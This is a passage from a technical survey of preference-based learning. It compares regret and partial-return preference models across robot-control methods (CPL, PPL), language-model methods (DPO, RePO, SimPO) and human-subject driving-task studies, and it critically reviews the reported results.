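PPL corrects the error in the example. Once it has learned from other comparisons that R has probability 0.119 at s1, it assigns L at s0 a divergence of 2.127 for the agent's later mistake. The labels have log-odds of −1 for L over R, so the difference between the log-probabilities of L and R must be −1 + 2.127 = 1.127, which gives the correct probability of 0.755. If people judge by optimal-advantage regret, however, the correction introduces an error. Their labels already have the correct log-odds of 1.127, but PPL still adds 2.127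 and chooses L with probability 0.96.

Computing D exactly would mean running μ⁺ or μ⁻ from every recorded state and action. Cho and colleagues instead average over the next L steps of the segment itself (this L is a number of steps, unrelated to the action L). They replace each divergence with

(1/L) Σ_{l=1}^{L} log( μ(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l}) / π_θ(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l}) ).

With L = 0, they leave out this term and PPL becomes CPL.

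This approximation brings PPL closer to CPL than the exact loss suggests. Collecting the terms that contain π_θ gives CPL's log-probabilities, with weights that rise from 1 for the first action in a segment to 2 for every action after the first L. The behaviour policies μ⁺ and μ⁻ contribute only a constant for each pair. This constant makes the learner separate the two segments more strongly when the preferred actions were likely under μ⁺ and the rejected ones were unlikely under μ⁻. An appendix gives another version that uses the full KL divergence at each later state, which draws the policy towards the whole distribution μ⁺, not only towards the actions sampled from it.

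Often nobody knows which policy produced a recorded segment. PPL then uses a pseudo-label, which assumes that a deterministic policy chose exactly the observed actions. The fixed number disappears from the formula for this variant, leaving CPL with more weight on later actions. Cho and colleagues report that pseudo-labels reduce performance only a little when all the data came from a single policy, but considerably more when the data came from several. This supports their claim that knowing the policy helps with mixed data.

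### PPL's results on mixed data

Cho and colleagues used the same six MetaWorld tasks. Their homogeneous datasets came from policies with success rates of about 50%, and their heterogeneous datasets mixed data from policies with success rates of 20% and 50%. They trained each method four times and reported the highest point of its averaged learning curve. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a simple baseline, only imitates the preferred segments. The table gives success rates in percent for the heterogeneous sparse data.

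| Task | SFT | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 12.2 | 48.0 | 18.0 | 83.8 |
| Button Press | 63.7 | 71.0 | 50.8 | 83.5 |
| Door Open | 17.8 | 44.1 | 18.5 | 34.3 |
| Drawer Open | 38.7 | 47.5 | 32.1 | 60.8 |
| Plate Slide | 70.7 | 72.0 | 67.3 | 71.2 |
| Sweep Into | 60.7 | 64.3 | 55.5 | 63.3 |

PPL has a clear lead on three of the six tasks, and it and P-IQL are nearly equal on Plate Slide and Sweep Into. P-IQL has the higher success rate in 10 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, including Door Open in all four datasets, although Cho and colleagues write that PPL consistently outperforms the other methods. PPL has about 6% as many parameters as P-IQL.

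On Door Open, PPL had the highest return despite its low success rate. Cho and colleagues conclude that the task's reward function is imprecise enough for a policy to exploit. The labels came from the same reward function, so a policy could fit them well and still fail to open the door.

Averages over the six tasks show how each method copes with mixed data.

| Dataset | SFT | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
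|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous, dense | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| Homogeneous, sparse | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Heterogeneous, dense | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Heterogeneous, sparse | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

With sparse data, PPL drops 5.5 points when moving from homogeneous to heterogeneous data, while the other methods drop about 11. With dense data, PPL drops 10.7 points, about the same as P-IQL, which doesn't use policy labels. The heterogeneous data also contain worse behaviour on average, so part of every drop may be due to that rather than to confusing one policy with another.

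CPL's scores are harder to explain. It scores below SFT in 21 of the 24 combinations, even though SFT learns nothing from rejected segments. Likelihood mismatch between policies can't be the whole reason, because CPL also does badly on the homogeneous data. On Bin Picking it reaches 22.7% with the new homogeneous dense data, but 76.0% when Cho and colleagues rerun it on Hejna and colleagues' original dense data. On that original data, CPL and PPL are about equal, with averages of 64.0% and 65.0% for dense comparisons and 61.9% and 63.1% for sparse ones.

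The two sets of experiments differed in several ways. Hejna and colleagues' code cut off each recording after the robot succeeded, while Cho and colleagues kept the full recordings. Cho and colleagues also skipped a step that made the regret estimates more accurate, which they acknowledge may have made their labels noisier. They list dropout, a technique against overfitting, only for their reproduction of CPL's original results. PPL was clearly more robust to the combined changes, but the experiments don't isolate the reason.

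The main limitation of the evidence from both papers is that a program generated the MetaWorld labels from estimated regret. The results show that these methods can work if preferences follow the regret model, but not that people's preferences follow it.

The labels also appear to follow CPL's version of regret. Cho and colleagues say they aimed to follow Hejna and colleagues' labelling procedure, which scores segments by optimal-advantage regret and ignores the behaviour policy. If so, PPL outperformed CPL on labels that fit CPL's assumptions better than its own. PPL's extra terms may therefore help for reasons unrelated to how people judge, such as keeping the learned policy close to good recorded behaviour. Hejna and colleagues' labelling formula also assumes deterministic transitions, so these tests provide little evidence about the random environments that motivated PPL.

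Policy labels are easier to obtain when the learner collects its own data, because it can record which version of its policy produced each segment. Cho and colleagues tested PPL in this setting on five tasks against PEBBLE, which learns a reward model and explores without rewards before training. PPL started from scratch and reached similar success rates with 8.8% as many parameters, although its performance depended heavily on which segments were chosen for comparison. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* adapts the regret formulation to language models.

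### Extensions to safety

A policy that completes a task well can still be dangerous, and a single preference label doesn't show how a person weighed success against safety. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) add a separate label marking each segment as safe or unsafe. Their algorithm, PreSa, minimises the KL-regularised version of CPL's loss under a constraint based on these labels. The policy must make safe segments likely enough, and unsafe ones unlikely enough, that the average probability it assigns to the safety labels reaches a chosen threshold. A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weight of the constraint during training.

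Most of their tests used synthetic preferences based on cumulative reward, although CPL's loss assumes regret. They justify this by noting that the optimal advantage is a reshaped reward with the same optimal policy. The two rewards do share an optimal policy, but they still produce different preference labels. In the two-step example, partial-return comparisons at s0 would teach CPL to play L with probability 0.269. In a small test with human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, PreSa drove safely 85% of the time, compared with 77% for CPL trained on people's overall preferences. Each method was tested on 30 trajectories per task, ten from each of three training runs, so the difference is two or three trajectories per task.

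Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, use no safety labels and instead assume that people who want different things from an agent still agree on what is unsafe. A single reward model trained on everyone's preferences can learn to avoid danger, but it also picks up the goals of whoever supplied most of the data. Lin and Brown instead learn a set of skills from the preferences, using either CPL or a reward-based method. They then train a second policy to combine the skills for a new task, using only that task's reward. The skills are supposed to keep this policy safe. In simulation, the method greatly reduced safety violations compared with optimising the task reward alone. Lin and Brown also prove that shared preferences rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one, but the proof assumes that each person cares more about avoiding danger than about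 anything else the agent could achieve.

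## What changes when the policy is a language model?

Developers usually fine-tune language models on comparisons between two complete responses to the same prompt. Preference models based on reward and on optimal-advantage regret give the same probabilities for these pairs, although they give different probabilities for many pairs of robot segments. This is why Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which starts from rewards, has the same loss as the KL-regularised version of CPL, which starts from regret.

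### Direct Preference Optimization

Treat the whole response y to a prompt x as a single action. The optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective is then

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/α) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/α).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive to compute. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

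r(x,y) = α log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + α log Z(x).

Under the logistic model, only the difference between the two rewards matters. Both responses answer the same prompt, so α log Z(x) cancels. Putting the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of π* gives the loss for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻:

−log logistic( α log( π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − α log( π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ).

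(The paper writes β for the temperature α.) Each training step raises the log-probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, weighted by how wrongly the current policy orders the pair. The weight is one half for every pair at the start, when π_θ equals π_ref, and shrinks towards zero as the policy learns to separate the two responses. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

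The cancellation also limits what DPO can learn about the reward. Adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the reward changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy, because it raises the rewards of all responses to that prompt equally. In the notation used so far, f is the shaping function β at the prompt, and the term −γE[β(s')] vanishes because the episode ends after the response. Among rewards that differ only by such a function, DPO uses the one with Z(x) = 1, which is α log(π/π_ref). Earlier RLHF systems often used the one whose average is zero for each prompt.

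Suppose one prompt has two possible responses with rewards of 5 and 4, and another has two with rewards of 1 and 0. With α = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy chooses the better response 73.1% of the time for both prompts. The DPO scores are 0.380 and −0.620 for both prompts, so the response worth 4 scores lower than the response worth 1. Normalising the scores to an average of zero gives 0.5 and −0.5 for each prompt, which still places the response worth 4 below the response worth 1.

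A separate reward model trained on these comparisons has the same problem. It gives the responses to each prompt some average score, but the data don't determine that average, because no comparison links responses to different prompts. Developers who want to know which prompts a model answers badly therefore need ratings on a common scale, or comparisons across prompts.

### One token at a time

A language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) redoes the derivation at the token level. The state is the prompt and all tokens so far. An action adds the next token, so the transition is deterministic. The episode finishes with an end-of-response token, and there is no discounting. The reward may arrive at any token, instead of only at the end.

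Every reward with the optimal policy π* has the form

r(s,a) = α log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) + β(s) − β(s'),

where β is the soft value function for that reward. Summing over a complete response of T tokens gives

Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) = α Σ_t log( π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t) ) + β(s_0) − β(s_T),

because each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The final value β(s_T) is zero, since nothing follows the end of the response. The initial value β(s_0) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when people compare two responses to that prompt. What remains is the difference between two sums of optimal advantages. The partial-return and optimal-advantage models therefore give identical probabilities, even if the responses differ in length. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the sum of the log-ratios is also the log-ratio in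 the DPO loss.

In the two-step example, LL's return is 1 higher than R's. The soft advantages sum to −0.408 for LL and −1.408 for R, or to 0.760 and −0.240 with a uniform reference policy. The difference is again 1, so both models give a probability of 0.731 that LL is preferred.

Comparing complete responses loses no information that affects the policy. A prompt and its continuations form a tree, in which only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. If two token-level rewards give every complete response to a prompt the same total, up to a constant for that prompt, they differ only by a shaping term. Its β at each state is the constant minus the difference accumulated along the path to that state. Unlimited comparisons among all responses therefore identify the reward's equivalence class, but they can't determine at which token the reward arrived.

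The shaping function also appears in the network's logits. A language model outputs a number called a logit for each possible next token, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. One can read the logits, scaled by the temperature, as soft Q-values. Adding the same number to every logit in a state changes β(s) and the implied reward but not the probabilities.

Rafailov and colleagues examined whether DPO's token scores, α log(π_θ/π_ref), locate mistakes even though training used only comparisons of whole responses. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then inserted two errors into a summary about a job offer: a salary of 250k instead of 38k, and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The scores were low at both errors and changed little elsewhere. This result is qualitative and comes from selected examples, but it matches what the theory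 predicts for an advantage, which falls at the token that spoils the response even if nobody attached a penalty to that token.

The same identity implies that the continuation a search scores highest is the most probable one under π*. If the search adds up the rewards and reference terms along a continuation and then adds the value of its last state, the values telescope and leave a constant plus α times the continuation's log-probability under π*. In the summarisation experiment, keeping the five most probable partial responses at each step raised the win rate by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. The learned policy isn't exactly π*, so a wider search also finds more of its errors.

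DPO often lowers the probability of preferred responses during training, even though it is meant to favour them. This is partly because the average score of responses sampled from the reference policy is −α KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which starts at zero and must fall as the policy changes. If developers have first trained the reference policy to imitate the preferred responses, the fall affects those responses too. Rafailov and colleagues warn that the probability then moves to responses outside the data, which could cause overfitting.

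### When the two models disagree

The proof requires complete responses to the same prompt and a sum discounted in the same way as the values. The table shows what happens to the preference probabilities when one of these conditions fails, or when regret counts the behaviour policy. The table uses soft values without a reference policy, at α = 1.

| Comparison | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
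| LL with R | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| L with R at s0 only | 0.269 | 0.755 |
| A response worth 4 to one prompt with a response worth 1 to another | 0.953 | 0.269 |
| LL with R, values at γ = 0.5 but unweighted sums | 0.731 | 0.484 |
| LL with R, from a policy that flips a coin at s1 | 0.731 | 0.638 |

Partial responses matter most in practice because developers increasingly collect labels on single steps of a chain of reasoning. Two unfinished proofs may both have a reward of zero so far. The partial-return model predicts that people will be indifferent between them, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the more promising proof, choosing it 88% of the time if its value is 2 higher.

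The two models differ only when the values are discounted and the sums aren't. If both sums give step t a weight of γ^t, the shaping terms still telescope, and at γ = 0.5 both models rate LL and R equally.

Regret that accounts for the behaviour policy differs even for complete responses. In the last row, the regret for the first L includes the mistakes that the policy makes on average at s1, even though this response chose L there.

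A conversation breaks the conditions in another way, because a complete reply is only part of the exchange. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, point out that developers of systems such as ChatGPT learn a score from comparisons within conversations and then train the model to maximise it one reply at a time. If the score is a reward, this amounts to setting the discount factor to zero and ignoring the rest of the conversation. The procedure is justified only if the score is an optimal advantage, which already includes the effect on later turns, so the reply with the highest score is the correct choice. The user's next message is also random given the conversation so far, so the proof for the deterministic case doesn't cover a whole conversation.

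### Regret-based Preference Optimization

Kim and colleagues build their method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), on the behaviour-policy version of regret. They argue that people judge a partial solution by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with what else the author could have done. Using the KL-regularised deviation theorem, they score each step of a response by its negated regret,

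α log( π_θ(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) − α D(μ ‖ π_θ; s,a),

where μ is the policy that wrote the response. The first term is DPO's, and the second lowers the score if μ is likely to depart from the learned policy later.

Like PPL, RePO estimates D from the recorded response, but it averages over all remaining steps instead of a fixed number. This requires the probability that μ gave each token, which developers can record when they generate the data. For older datasets, a version called RePO_det uses the same kind of pseudo-label as PPL.

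As in PPL, this estimate gives later log-probabilities more weight, and μ affects only the margin for each pair. If each token is a step, the weight in a 300-token response is 1 for the first token, 1.7 for the middle one and 7.3 for the last. RePO is therefore close to a DPO loss that emphasises the end of the response, which is where the answer appears in mathematics.

Kim and colleagues also state a lemma to explain why RePO should favour finished solutions. Under this lemma, an accepted final answer has no more regret than the average earlier step if μ is at least as close to the optimal policy as to the reference policy. The proof has a sign error, and the lemma is false in general. Suppose the reference policy chooses with equal probability between a right method worth 1 and a wrong one worth 0, and the right method leaves only one possible answer. Let μ be the optimal policy, with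 α = 1. The final answer then has zero regret, because all policies give it with certainty. The average regret of the first step is −0.11, since KL-regularised regret is negative for actions that the optimal policy favours more than the reference does. The final answer therefore has more regret than the earlier step, even though μ meets the lemma's condition.

### Does leaving β out help?

Kim and colleagues argue that invariance to β is useful when data are limited. In theory, adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing, but a learner with few data may add it only to the responses it has seen. Consider one prompt with three responses, a uniform reference policy and α = 1. The learner has estimated rewards of 1 and 0 for two responses, and its network gives the third, which nobody has judged, a default reward of 0. The policy then chooses the third response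 21% of the time. If the estimates for the first two were both 5 higher, it would choose the third 0.2% of the time, and if they were 5 lower, 98%. All three sets of estimates fit the comparisons equally well, but lower estimates make the policy choose untested responses more often.

Developers of reward-based methods deal with this by anchoring the reward. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other sampled responses. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average of a group of responses to the same prompt and also divides by their standard deviation σ. Subtracting a group average only sets the value of β at the prompt, but dividing by σ multiplies the effective temperature by σ. Kim and colleagues give this factor as 1/σ and conclude that the set of optimal policies doesn't change. But if two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, standardising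 turns the rewards into 1 and −1, and the probability of the better response rises from 0.731 to 0.881 at α = 1. If the original rewards were only 0.1 apart, standardising would raise that probability from 0.525 to the same 0.881.

Another convention gives the answer "I don't know" a reward of zero, correct answers a positive reward and incorrect ones a negative reward. As with the economists' reference action, the choice of zero is arbitrary, since adding 5 to all three rewards leaves the policy unchanged. The gaps between the rewards do affect the policy. If a correct answer gets 1 and an incorrect one −3, a reward-maximiser should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. People's comparisons of responses can reveal these gaps if some of the responses say "I don't know".

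Like DPO, RePO needs no anchor, because both losses depend on the policy alone. The invariance does not fix the probability of an unseen response, however. As with CPL, the loss does not determine the probability of a response that was never judged, so that probability depends on the starting point and the optimiser. In the three-response example, a learner that starts from the uniform policy and adjusts one logit per response would end with a probability of 31% for the third response. The result is the same for DPO and RePO, which are identical for one-step responses.

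Relying on the invariance therefore mainly means not estimating the reward. Developers don't have to choose a scale that has no effect on the exact solution, and a badly calibrated reward model has one fewer way to distort training. But they get no estimate of whether the best response to a prompt is any good, and they still need a reference policy, more data or some other restraint to control the policy's behavior outside the data.

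### How well RePO works

Kim and colleagues tested RePO on two versions of Qwen3, an open language model, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For general chat, they had four other Qwen models each respond to about 16,000 prompts. GPT-5-mini scored the responses, and the researchers paired the best response to each prompt with a random one of the others. For mathematics, they had a single model write eight solutions to each problem, then made more than 60,000 pairs of one solution with the correct final answer and one with an incorrect answer.

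The table gives some of the results in percent. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks in which another model judges the responses, and GSM8K and MATH are sets of mathematics problems. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) learns from labels that mark single responses as good or bad, and its loss function is based on research on how people weigh gains and losses.

| Benchmark and model size | DPO | KTO | RePO | RePO_det |
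|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), 1.7B | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 | 35.0 |
| Arena-Hard, 1.7B | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 | 26.6 |
| Arena-Hard, 4B | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| GSM8K, 1.7B | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| GSM8K, 4B | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| MATH, 1.7B | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| MATH, 4B | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 | 65.7 |

RePO beats DPO in every row, by up to 15.6 points, but its results against KTO are mixed. KTO wins on Arena-Hard at both sizes and on four of the five mathematics benchmarks at 4B. When Kim and colleagues repeated the mathematics tests with five rounds of random sampling, KTO's average was higher than RePO's on GSM8K and MATH at both sizes (at 4B, 91.7 to 89.4 on GSM8K and 66.7 to 63.8 on MATH). KTO has no regret term, so the gap between RePO and DPO isn't strong evidence that DPO does worse because it lacks one.

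The design of the mathematics comparison also favours RePO. To avoid tuning each method separately, Kim and colleagues searched for good training settings only for their own two methods, which ended up with a learning rate ten times that of every other method. This difference could account for part of the gap.

Another experiment tested whether RePO already favors finished solutions. The researchers cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added about 30,000 pairs that ranked the full solution above the cut one. The extra pairs raised DPO's GSM8K score at 1.7B from 72.6 to 77.7, while RePO's stayed close to 80.5. However, DPO scores 77.3 in the main results, and against that baseline the extra pairs add only 0.4 points. At 4B, DPO's baseline is 85.2 in this experiment and 87.9 in the main results. On MATH, DPO's baseline is higher in this experiment, at 63.7 compared with 56.7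 in the main results. RePO's scores are the same in both. Until these differences are explained, the experiment is weak evidence of how much DPO gains from the extra pairs. RePO may gain little from them because its estimator weights the last tokens heavily.

Recording the behaviour policy made little difference in mathematics, where RePO and RePO_det scored within a point of each other on GSM8K and MATH. It mattered more in chat, where RePO beat RePO_det by 55.1 to 51.7 on AlpacaEval 2 at 4B. One model wrote all the mathematics solutions, while four wrote the chat responses, so this fits Cho and colleagues' finding that approximate labels do more harm when the data come from several policies.

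RePO_det also works with data from a different family of models. Kim and colleagues used it to train two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on solutions from Qwen. The base version's GSM8K score rose from 20.0 to 62.2, compared with 44.5 for DPO and 61.6 for KTO. The instruction-tuned version improved from 42.2 to 46.5 on MATH but fell from 82.0 to 80.4 on GSM8K. DPO lowered the instruction-tuned version's scores to 34.6 on MATH and 77.6 on GSM8K.

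These results show that the extra terms in the loss can improve training, but not that people judge by regret. Every pair in the main experiments consists of two complete responses to the same prompt, where partial return and optimal-advantage regret are equivalent. Only the behaviour-policy term could distinguish RePO's model from DPO's, and the labels didn't depend on the behaviour policy, since GPT-5-mini scored the text and a program checked the final answers. The likelihood mismatch that motivated Cho and colleagues doesn't explain the gains either, at least in its original form. Kim and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that random transitions can't be confused with poor policies when the next state is just the text so far plus the next step.

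### Training without a reference policy

DPO and RePO both compare the learned policy with a reference policy. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, ask what happens if developers drop it and use the plain entropy bonus. For a single-action response, the reward is then α log π*(y|x) + α log Z(x), and Z(x) cancels as before. The resulting loss is

−log logistic( α log π_θ(y⁺|x) − α log π_θ(y⁻|x) ).

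This is the core of Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), a popular method whose original paper contains no such derivation. SimPO also divides each log-probability by the length of the response and requires the preferred response to score higher than the other by a fixed margin. Çağatan and Akgün stress that neither addition follows from the maximum-entropy objective. Dividing by length breaks the derivation because it gives responses of different lengths different temperatures, so the terms in Z(x) no longer cancel.

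Each extra token adds entropy, so an agent can collect more of it by writing longer responses. In DPO, the reference policy counteracts this because longer responses are also less probable under π_ref. The reference policy also gives each pair of responses its own margin, which depends on how much more probable one response was than the other before training.

SimPO works well on fixed datasets, so Çağatan and Akgün tested whether the entropy bonus is also enough for online training, where the model generates new responses and a reward model scores them. The main danger in this setting is overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the responses get worse. Çağatan and Akgün trained three sizes of the Pythia language model on the Reddit summarisation task and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the summaries with human-written ones.

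At the learning rate that suits KL-regularised training, every entropy-regularised model overoptimised, whatever the size of the entropy bonus. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest model (1 billion parameters) improved, but it did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised at every setting and never beat the model it started from. The largest model (6.9 billion parameters) was stable at the lower rate. With KL regularisation, both larger models were stable even at the higher rate.

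Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to how each term responds when the policy drifts. The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference and pulls it back. The entropy bonus is larger for responses that are less probable under the policy, so it doesn't pull the policy back. To test this explanation, they reversed the sign of the bonus. With suitable settings, the 1-billion-parameter model then trained stably at the higher rate, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still failed to improve reliably. Much stricter limits on the size of each update didn't prevent overoptimisation in the larger model, which suggests that the optimiser wasn't the cause.

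The evidence comes from one task and one training run per setting, so the odd result that the middle-sized model did worst may be chance. Çağatan and Akgün also describe their evidence for the mechanism as correlational. Still, the failures are consistent with the theory. The maximum-entropy optimum is correct only for the reward the agent receives, and a learned reward is reliable mainly for responses like those in its training data. SimPO trained on a fixed dataset scores only the responses in that dataset, but the smallest model still overoptimised at the higher learning rate with every margin tested.

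## Do people judge by reward or by regret, and what if the learner assumes the wrong one?

Most of the labels in the experiments so far came from programs or language models, so they aren't evidence of how people judge. The main human evidence comes from Knox and colleagues, who taught people a simple driving task and its rewards, then asked them to compare short clips. Everyone had learned the same reward function, so the team could calculate each clip's partial return and regret and see which matched the answers better.

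### The driving task

A delivery van moves one cell at a time on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 50 and hitting a sheep gives −50, and both end the episode. Any other move gives −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. A coin in the new cell adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Coins stay in place, but a move onto one gives at most 0 in total. Nothing is random. Participants saw the rewards as dollar amounts and learned that the goal was to maximise profit.

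Knox and colleagues designed the task so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route from most cells. This makes the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour.

The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played practice maps that taught one or two rules at a time, drove two episodes of the real task and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. They could answer left, right, "same" or "can't tell", and the analysis excluded "can't tell" answers. The researchers removed 58 people who scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a comprehension test, and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. The other 50 people supplied 1,812 preferences over 1,245 different pairs.

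Two features of this design affect how far the results generalise. First, only 35% of the participants remained after filtering. Hitting a sheep is very bad under both models, so the filter doesn't directly select people who judge by regret. But people who understand a task well are also more likely to know what good driving could achieve, and hurried or confused raters may judge differently. Second, the researchers deliberately included many pairs for which the models predict different preferences. This makes the models easier to tell apart, but regret's lead would probably be smaller on pairs where the models mostly agree.

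### How well each model predicted the choices

Knox and colleagues gave each model the true reward function and fitted only a scale factor, which sets how consistently people choose the better clip. They then measured the cross-entropy loss on held-out answers. This is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual answer, so lower is better.

They also fitted a more flexible model, which scores a clip by a weighted sum of the value of its first state, the rewards inside it and the value of its last state. Partial return and regret are both special cases, because the task is deterministic. The weights in the table are relative to the weight on the rewards.

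| Model | Value of first state | Rewards in clip | Value of last state | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | – | – | – | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.620 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.573 |
| Fitted weights | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.548 |

Regret predicts the answers better than partial return. It achieves 83% of the flexible model's improvement over a coin flip, while partial return achieves 50%. Neither predicts individual answers well. Regret's loss of 0.573 corresponds to a probability of about 56% for a typical answer, compared with 54% for partial return. Part of the reason is that a "same" answer counts as half a vote for each clip, which gives a loss of at least 0.693 under any of these models.

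A separate test, which doesn't depend on the logistic formula, used only pairs in which the first clip's partial return was lower by exactly 1 or exactly 2. Within each of these two groups, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more (a rank correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001). Partial return can't explain this, because the difference between the clips' partial returns was the same for every pair in a group.

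The fitted weights suggest that people give where a clip ends almost as much weight as regret requires, but give where it starts only about half the required weight. On ordinary road, a van with ten moves to go can still earn 41, since the first nine moves each give −1 and the last gives 50. Each additional move from the destination lowers this total by 1.

| Clip | Moves to destination, start → end | Partial return | Partial return plus value at the end | Regret |
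|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 → 7 | −3 | 41 | 0 |
| B | 6 → 7 | −3 | 41 | 4 |
| C | 10 → 11 | −3 | 37 | 4 |

Someone who judges by partial return rates all three equally. Someone who also counts the value at the end, but not the value at the start, rates A and B equally, although the van in B wasted its moves. Someone who judges by regret rates B and C equally. With the fitted weights, people would prefer A to B 67% of the time, A to C 78% of the time and B to C 64% of the time. People therefore seem to give a driver some credit for a good final position even when it results from a good start.

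### The policies learned from these answers

Knox and colleagues next hid the reward function and tried to recover it from the answers, once under each preference model. The learned reward was a weighted sum of six features of the grid. The regret learner also needed the optimal values for each candidate reward, which it approximated from a library of policies for 70 other reward functions. They removed from the library every policy that was optimal for the true reward. They then planned with each learned reward and scored the resulting policy under the true reward. Random driving scored 0, optimal driving scored 1, and anything above 0.9 counted as near-optimal.

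With about 180 labels or more, both learners always produced near-optimal driving, but the regret learner's average return was nearly always slightly higher. With 18 to 91 labels, the regret learner produced near-optimal driving more often. The difference in returns was statistically significant except with the smallest training sets (p = 0.076).

The learned rewards were also tested on 100 other grids with the same rewards but different layouts. The regret learner did at least as well as the partial-return learner at every training set size. The gap was largest with about 91 and 362 labels, where the partial-return learner failed to drive near-optimally about twice as often.

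The gap was much larger when Knox and colleagues used only their first batch of 1,437 preferences. The regret learner scored 0.999 and the partial-return learner scored −12.7, far worse than random driving. In that batch, the two clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before the episode ended, so comparisons by partial return couldn't determine the constant in the reward. The researchers collected a second batch specifically to help the partial-return learner, including clips in which the episode ends early. When they removed only the pairs with such clips from the full dataset, its score fell back to −12.7, so the failure was due more to the choice of clips than to how people judge them.

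The model that predicted people best didn't produce the best policies. At every training set size, the regret learner matched or beat learners that used either the flexible model or partial return plus the value at the end. How well a preference model fits people's answers is therefore only a rough guide to how useful it will be for learning a reward.

Hejna and colleagues also tested CPL on small sets of real human labels, with 100 or 500 comparisons for each dataset of simulated robot movement. CPL had the best score on one dataset from Hopper, a one-legged robot, but trailed on one from Walker, which has two legs. They suggest that the Walker labels may not follow the regret model, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the algorithms differ in more than their preference models. If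 it is right, people can easily adopt a rule other than regret for judging.

### Changing how people judge

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people follow a chosen preference model without changing the reward they cared about. They used the same kind of delivery task. Each experiment steered one group towards partial return and another towards regret, and included a control group.

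The first experiment showed 39 people the partial return of each clip next to it and 43 people the regret, without telling them to use the number. A control group had 42 people. People's answers shifted towards the model corresponding to the number they saw (p < 0.01). Rewards learned from the partial-return group led to near-optimal driving more often than those from the control group, except with the largest training sets, where the two were equal. The pattern for regret was similar. Engineers couldn't use this method in practice, because calculating either number requires the reward they are trying to learn.

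In the second experiment, people instead learned to calculate partial return or regret, practised with feedback and then compared clips without seeing any numbers. Each group had ten people, and all groups judged the same 50 pairs. Training also moved answers towards the intended model (p < 0.01 for both). Training in regret led to better learned rewards than no training, but training in partial return led to comparatively poor ones, even though the answers fitted the partial-return model better.

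In practice, engineers would have to train people on one task and collect labels on another, whose reward the engineers don't know. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by training people on the delivery task and then asking them to judge a spaceship game with different rewards. People trained in partial return kept judging by it in the new game (p < 0.01). The judgments of people trained in regret fitted the regret model slightly worse than the control group's, though not significantly. They also reported more trouble concentrating and following the method. The researchers suspect that learning to judge by regret and then learning a new game was too tiring.

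A third kind of intervention changed only the wording of the question. It moved answers towards either model, but the effect was significant only for some combinations of model and task.

These results make it hard to treat either model as a fixed fact about human psychology, because similar people with the same reward in mind gave different answers depending on what the screen showed and what they had practised. Earlier studies cited in the paper also found that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train a system, because they want it to learn a certain norm. Knox and colleagues' finding that regret fits better is therefore best read as a result about trained, attentive people answering a neutral question about a task they understand.

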